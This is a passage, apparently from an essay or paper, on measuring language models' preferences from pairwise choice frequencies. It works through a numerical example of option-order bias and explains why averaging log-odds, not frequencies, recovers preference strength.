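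This is good evidence that larger models have stable rankings, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the payoff gaps. In Xing's example with three options, the majorities contain no cycle, yet the frequencies are misleading about the payoffs. A language model that could easily detect some differences between outcomes but not others might produce the same pattern.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the results, which prevents a preference for the first-listed option from looking like a preference for an outcome. But combining the frequencies can still distort the estimated strength of the preference. Suppose a model's preference for an outcome contributes 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, while listing it first adds 3 and listing it second subtracts 3. The model picks that outcome 98% of the time when it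 comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The combined frequency is 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2. Averaging the log-odds instead would give the correct value of 1, provided that the effect of order adds to that of preference.

Changes in wording allow a similar check. If a new wording multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, it has changed only λ, and the ratios between payoff gaps remain the same. If it changes some log-odds by a much larger factor than others, the frequencies partly reflect the wording, and the learner can't treat them as measurements of a single set of payoffs.

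A learner could also compare the frequencies with an independent measure, much as O'Donoghue and colleagues compared choices with stated values. The learner could add money or another benefit to the less preferred outcome until the model switches. If the frequencies track strength of preference, switching should take more compensation in pairs where the model's original choices were more lopsided.
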